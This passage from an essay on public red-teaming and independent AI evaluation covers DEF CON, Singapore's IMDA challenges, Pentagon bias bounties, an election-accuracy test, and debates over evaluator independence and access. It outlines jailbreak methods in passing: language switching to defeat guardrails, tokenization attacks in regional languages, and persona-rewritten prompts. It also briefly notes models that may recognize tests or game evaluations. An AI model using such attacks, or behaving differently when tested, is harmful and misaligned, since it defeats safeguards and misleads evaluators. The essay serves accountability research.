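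The trial also showed that organizers can't use a report that nobody on the panel understands. The same problem came up at DEF CON in 2024. Shea-Blymyer earned his first bounty by switching between English, Japanese and Korean until OLMo's guardrails failed. The judges had trouble grading foreign-language samples, and on the second day they required all submissions in English. That made grading manageable but kept players from further testing a weakness that one of them had just found.

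Singapore built its exercises around this problem. IMDA, the country's digital regulator, ran the first one with Humane Intelligence in November 2024 and reported on it in *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. Specialists in culture, language and AI from nine Asian countries helped choose the three main bias concerns for each country, then tested four models for stereotypes about groups in their own countries. They produced more than 1,000 successful prompts, and over 300 people then joined an online round.

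In January 2026, a second exercise tested for leaks of confidential data. Teams from 14 countries attacked the same seven simulated apps in English and in a regional language. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), attacks that exploited how a model breaks text into pieces succeeded 53% of the time in regional languages and 22% in English. Attacks that relied on social norms or authority succeeded less often in regional languages (26%) than in English (38%). A developer who tested only in English would have underestimated how well the first kind of attack worked in regional languages and overestimated the second.

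In one Cambodian attack, asking in Khmer for help learning the word that solved the level revealed a password. An English request for hints failed, but IMDA acknowledged that the two prompts differed in more than language. The 2026 event was also invitation-only, and each partner institute nominated five people. These results are good evidence that local knowledge helps testers find flaws, but weaker evidence for opening tests to anyone.

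### Government tests with few published results

The NIST pilot that Humane Intelligence ran in late 2024 was more open. Its 457 participants tested three models in everyday settings. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. These goals were clearer than "find something harmful." Organizers then picked a team from the 30 best scorers for an exercise at the CAMLIS security conference, where two groups attacked office software from four suppliers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, which several of the organizers co-wrote, describes how both exercises were designed but doesn't give the number of flaws found, so its claim that the approach produces meaningful results is hard to check.

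The Pentagon's bias bounty left even less evidence. It opened in January 2024 with $24,000 in prizes, and Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* reported that it would be the first of two. The organizers asked for cases where an open-source chatbot treated legally protected groups unequally in situations relevant to the military. According to Executive Gov (2024), the partners were ConductorAI, Bugcrowd and BiasBounty.AI, the site Bias Buccaneers had used for its 2022 contest.

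The winner, a security professional named Keith Hoodlet, published some findings in securingdev's *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The model discriminated against pregnant women, and it tended to assume that senior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!" Either bias could affect real decisions if the military used such a model for personnel matters. Hoodlet's account does not give an overall failure rate.

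A later Pentagon pilot with Humane Intelligence tested three models for use in military medicine. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the pilot uncovered hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, including demographic bias. Officials would not share much more about them, so they could be hundreds of serious problems or a few problems reported many times.

### The public, experts and automated tools

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, a survey by Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), found five programs between 2021 and 2024, all run by US organizations. It found no sign of the Pentagon's second bounty, no published outcome for the Bias Buccaneers contest, and no company other than Twitter that had run a bias bounty on its own AI tool. Four of the programs were open to the public, but most winners had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI.

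This is awkward for Williams, who wanted people beyond the usual experts to take part, but the tasks partly explain it. One Humane Intelligence contest asked for a model that could recognize extremist images, which few people without training could build. Another, about choosing sites for planting trees in India, accepted position papers, and its winners had backgrounds in ecology and economics as well as engineering. People without coding skills seem more likely to win when the organizers accept something other than code.

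Automated tools are a cheaper alternative. They can repeat a prompt hundreds of times, which volunteers don't want to do, to measure how often a model fails. CSET found them useful for this but noted that people still have to decide which failures are worth looking for. Kucenko and colleagues describe a trial in which 83 students, in 36 teams, looked for groups of people on whom a model performed badly. Teams that combined their own analysis with automated methods did better than those that relied on algorithms alone.

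In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the variety as well. They had GPT-4o rewrite attack prompts as different characters, and used the same model as both target and judge. Without characters, 11% of the attacks succeeded. With characters generated to fit each prompt, 23% succeeded when the characters were red-teaming experts and 15% when they were ordinary users, but the ordinary-user prompts were more varied. This fits the idea that experts find more flaws while the public tries a wider range of attacks.

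It is only a hint, though, because none of these studies gave the public, experts and an automated tool the same model and the same amount of time. The yoga instructor and stay-at-home mother among Deng and colleagues' ordinary users were descriptions the researchers had written, and a real yoga instructor might have asked something GPT-4o would never have generated.

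## Can outside testing hold developers to account?

Public testing protects people only if the developer fixes the flaws testers find, and a developer can take part without promising to fix any. Critics therefore suspect that these events are partly publicity. In their view, companies choose whether to attend, negotiate the terms, and take credit for openness.

Feffer and colleagues put this most harshly when they warned of "security theater." Researchers from Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of technology, attended DEF CON 2023 and were less harsh. In *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023) worried that hype about red teaming would crowd out debate about the method and about other protections people need. They argued that red teaming finds flaws in a plan but "is not a plan" itself, and that it supports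 accountability only if laws and enforcement are already in place. They also praised the event for letting amateurs take part. Blili-Hamelin worked for one of the event's partner organizations, so the criticism came partly from an insider.

In an October 2023 policy brief, *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues wrote that red teaming doesn't work as "a seal of approval," because testers can vouch only for the inputs they tried. They wanted developers to commit staff and money to repairs before an exercise starts, and to offer redress to people a live system has already harmed.

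The institute's 2025 report, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, drew on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues objected that the public got to test only systems that companies had already built. They asked whether the public was "an object being secured, or a resource being used," which is close to the charge that the events were publicity. But they also valued the events as public education, as Williams did.

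### How the companies came to DEF CON

Sven Cattell's retrospective for AI Village supports part of the charge. A few developers showed interest in 2022, when he began planning the event. After ChatGPT came out that November, people posted its harmful answers online without warning OpenAI first, and the developers lost interest. Cattell's contacts at the companies understood what he wanted, "but the lawyers and communications people did not." This fits Williams's remark that legal departments exist to protect the company. The organizers had decided to cancel the event by the end of January 2023.

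Austin Carson, founder of the nonprofit SeedAI, revived the plan with a trial at the SXSW festival in March. Officials from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy liked the idea, and with their support the companies came back. Cattell recalled that once the White House was going to announce the event, each company needed approval from its highest levels. The companies chose to attend, but probably under some pressure, since refusing would have been awkward to explain to the White House.

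The negotiations ended with two conditions: the organizers would hide which company's model a player was attacking, and disclosure would come six months after the event. Cattell's team had planned from the start to tell developers of flaws first and publish them after an agreed delay, a practice called coordinated disclosure, so the six-month wait wasn't simply a concession to the companies. The team also wanted secured laptops, partly to make players less tempted to break the agreement.

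A delay gives developers time to make repairs. Anonymity is harder to defend as a way to get models repaired, because people who don't know whose model failed can't press that company to fix it. But anonymity made it easier for nervous companies to join the event, which might not have happened without it.

Cattell had modeled his approach to the companies on DEF CON's medical device lab, where hackers report a flaw to the manufacturer at once and publish after it has been fixed. At the 2023 chatbot event, publication went by date instead, which had the advantage that a developer couldn't delay it by leaving a flaw unfixed. The organizers' full report took about eight months.

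### Did anyone fix anything?

Alan Mislove, an official at the White House science office, wrote in August 2023 that the organizers would give the companies the data "so they can improve their LLMs." Neither he nor Cattell mentioned an actual fix, and none of the eight developers appears to have publicly credited one to the event. Some may have used the data without saying so, but outsiders can't check because the published data had no company names. The 2024 event did better, since OLMo's developer changed its model card in response to a named participant's report.

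Expert evaluators have much the same problem. The best evidence comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 179 findings of significant risk in these reports and looked for a public response to each. They counted a response only if it was a specific and proportionate measure, such as a model change or new safeguard, that the company explicitly linked to the finding.

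Casper and his colleagues found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. This strict test probably overstates how often companies did nothing, since a company can fix a flaw without crediting whoever found it, but it fairly measures how much outsiders can verify. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of a wider set of 211 findings, and that only one case involved binding action.

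### Open is not the same as independent

Companies have decent reasons for keeping some testing private. Publishing a jailbreak before the developer has a fix shows anyone who wants to misuse the model how to do it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced developers, acknowledges that many details about safety and security are "legitimately confidential" and take an expert to interpret.

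Organizers of public tests reply that a developer working in private sets its own standard and then decides whether it has met it. One organizer, whom Singh and colleagues call Emily, said safety has to be "defined continuously by a broad range of people," which is why she helped put on a public competition.

Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different things. Participation is about who gets to test and say what counts as a failure, while independence is about whether the developer can influence who tests, what they examine and what they publish. An evaluator can turn down a developer's money, keep full control of its report, and still never consult the public. At DEF CON 2023, by contrast, anyone at the conference could line up to take part, but the event depended on the consent of eight companies. The organizers needed special access keys because a company might otherwise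 have banned them for sending so many abusive prompts.

Humane Intelligence has a stronger record on participation than on independence. Staff from two of the companies tested at DEF CON helped analyze the results, and Google's philanthropic arm later supported the nonprofit's bounties, though neither fact shows that anyone softened a result.

In September 2026, Chowdhury signed an open letter on evaluators as chief executive of Humane Intelligence PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose). The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for organizations that work inside AI companies to have no other significant business with them. A company that sold reviews to model owners could fail that condition with developers that were its clients and still meet it with others.

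### A test that needed no permission

In the fall of 2026, the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested how seven chatbots and AI search tools answered questions about the midterm elections. The products were public, so the nonprofit didn't need to negotiate terms with the developers. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that the nonprofit's contractor, Dewey Digital, took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and gathered 151,872 answers covering 63 close races.

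In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. On voting questions, Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten. The researchers also asked four questions in Spanish in three states. The tools refused, returned an error or failed to answer 32% of the time in Spanish, against 14% for the same questions in English. A research firm found this disparity, which is the kind of unequal treatment Williams wanted the public to report.

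The nonprofit was independent of the developers but not necessarily neutral. It said it had tested attacks on Democratic candidates in ten races, but mentioned no matching tests for Republicans. Any partisan bias shouldn't affect the error rates on deadlines and voting rules, which anyone can check against official sources.

In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR the day before the election. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, Anthropic disputed the method. Part of the test had used Claude's API, which lets software send prompts to the model without going through the website. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive as a result. The nonprofit replied that its internal comparison had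 found Claude's API and website answers similar.

The dispute had come up before. Researchers who had tested chatbots with election officials reported in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) that half the answers were inaccurate, and acknowledged that developer interfaces "don't always provide the same answers" as the websites. In 2026 the nonprofit could have helped settle the matter by publishing its full comparison, and Anthropic could have helped by running the same questions on its website and releasing the answers.

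Some changes accompanied the criticism. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on its website to handle requests for voting advice better. Anthropic's update sounds more like a response to NPR's own experiment, in which four of five chatbots eventually listed candidates for a voter to consider, than to wrong registration deadlines. It may have been a response to neither, since Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) had already described stronger election safeguards on October 14. Neither company's change would meet the Harvard researchers' standard, because Microsoft gave no details and Anthropic didn't credit the test.

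Anthropic also pointed out that users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. This is a reasonable reply about candidate lists, but it does little to address wrong deadlines. Questions about deadlines would fall within the much larger group of conversations about elections or voting, which made up about 0.51% by the company's own count.

### What testers get to see

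The argument over Claude's API was really about access. A tester with nothing but a chat window can show that a failure happens, but usually not why. Deeper access answers more questions:

| Access | What testers can learn | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Whether an ordinary user could run into a failure | What causes it |
| Developer interface | How often it happens over thousands of prompts | Whether the public version does the same |
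| Model without its guardrails | What it could do if someone got past them | Whether it behaves differently when tested |
| Model internals | What the model computes as it answers, perhaps including signs that it recognizes a test | Whether the company follows its safety procedures |
| Company records and staff | How the company trained and checked the model, and what it knew about a flaw | Whatever staff leave out |

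Model internals are the numbers a model learns in training and the values it calculates while producing an answer. They matter more now that developers release models as agents, which pursue goals and use tools with little supervision. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates such models, argued that tests must be hard to game because agents choose their own strategies. It noted that the companies that gave outsiders access to models before release did so voluntarily.

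*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for deep access to become routine and proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would hold up even against deception. It also reports that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who make extensive use of non-public information. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories ask for about as much access as a company gives its highly privileged employees, including the same data, tools and offices, and private conversations with staff.

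The openness Williams wants is hard to combine with close scrutiny. The election researchers didn't need anyone's permission, but they couldn't see why Claude got a deadline wrong. An evaluator working inside Anthropic might find out, but would need Anthropic's permission. Developers are unlikely to give a few thousand conference-goers the same access. Access alone isn't enough either, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), because evaluators still have to turn what they see into results other people can use.

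### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. The Forum's letter, which more than 100 people signed, set conditions for this. Evaluators should have full editorial control, and no payment should depend on what they find. Companies should let them publish after a time-limited review that removes only sensitive material such as trade secrets and private data. The signatories also wanted protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but they didn't specify who should provide the money.

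Anthropic soon made a deal with Accenture, a consulting firm, to place specialists inside Anthropic to monitor how it develops AI, according to *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* (Kelly, 2026). Such a deal can give evaluators a much closer look than a public event can, but the developer still has a say in who the evaluators are. The following month, the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad asked in a Just Security article, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations would create meaningful oversight. Her question applies to any voluntary arrangement, since a company that allows one evaluation can refuse the next.

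Specialist nonprofits are an alternative to consulting firms, but people distrust them too. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. Huo (2026) reported doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence in the NPR article *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

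Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, made this complaint in the most detail. He argued that the Forum's twelve member organizations were closely tied to the AI industry and to effective altruist charities. One of his examples was Guidelight, whose chief executive used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. Ties like this make it harder for the public to trust a favorable report, though they don't prove that anyone changed a finding, and a former employee may know better than most where to look for problems.

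His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines the Forum's independence standard, AEF-1. By his reading, its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and its donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines a company offering its evaluator a job at four times the salary during the evaluation.

Better rules could close most of those gaps, but his point about future access is harder to address. An evaluator who wants to return next year has a reason to be lenient this year, even if unpaid, and no conflict-of-interest policy can remove that reason while the company decides who gets access.

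### Audits required by law

A legal requirement could take the decision away from the developer. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and what can go wrong, according to Johnson's (2026) CalMatters report, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

Bak-Coleman noted that the idea of evaluators inside AI companies borrows from nuclear safety, where resident inspectors work at power plants. Those inspectors work for a government regulator, and a plant's owner can't replace them with friendlier ones. If a law only required developers to hire an auditor, the developer would still pick the auditor, and auditors would still compete for its business.

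Mandatory audits could also overlook the people Williams had in mind. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people." A company could point to a clean audit when someone complains about a harm that the auditors never looked for. The signatories of the Forum's letter seem to have seen this risk, because they wanted embedded evaluators to complement broader access for independent researchers, not replace it.

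Casper and his colleagues at the Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up could make companies act more consistently on what evaluators find. Lawmakers could also require developers to respond to reports from the public. A developer wouldn't have to accept every complaint, but it would have to say what it had done about each serious one. None of the companies at DEF CON in 2023 appears to have done so publicly.
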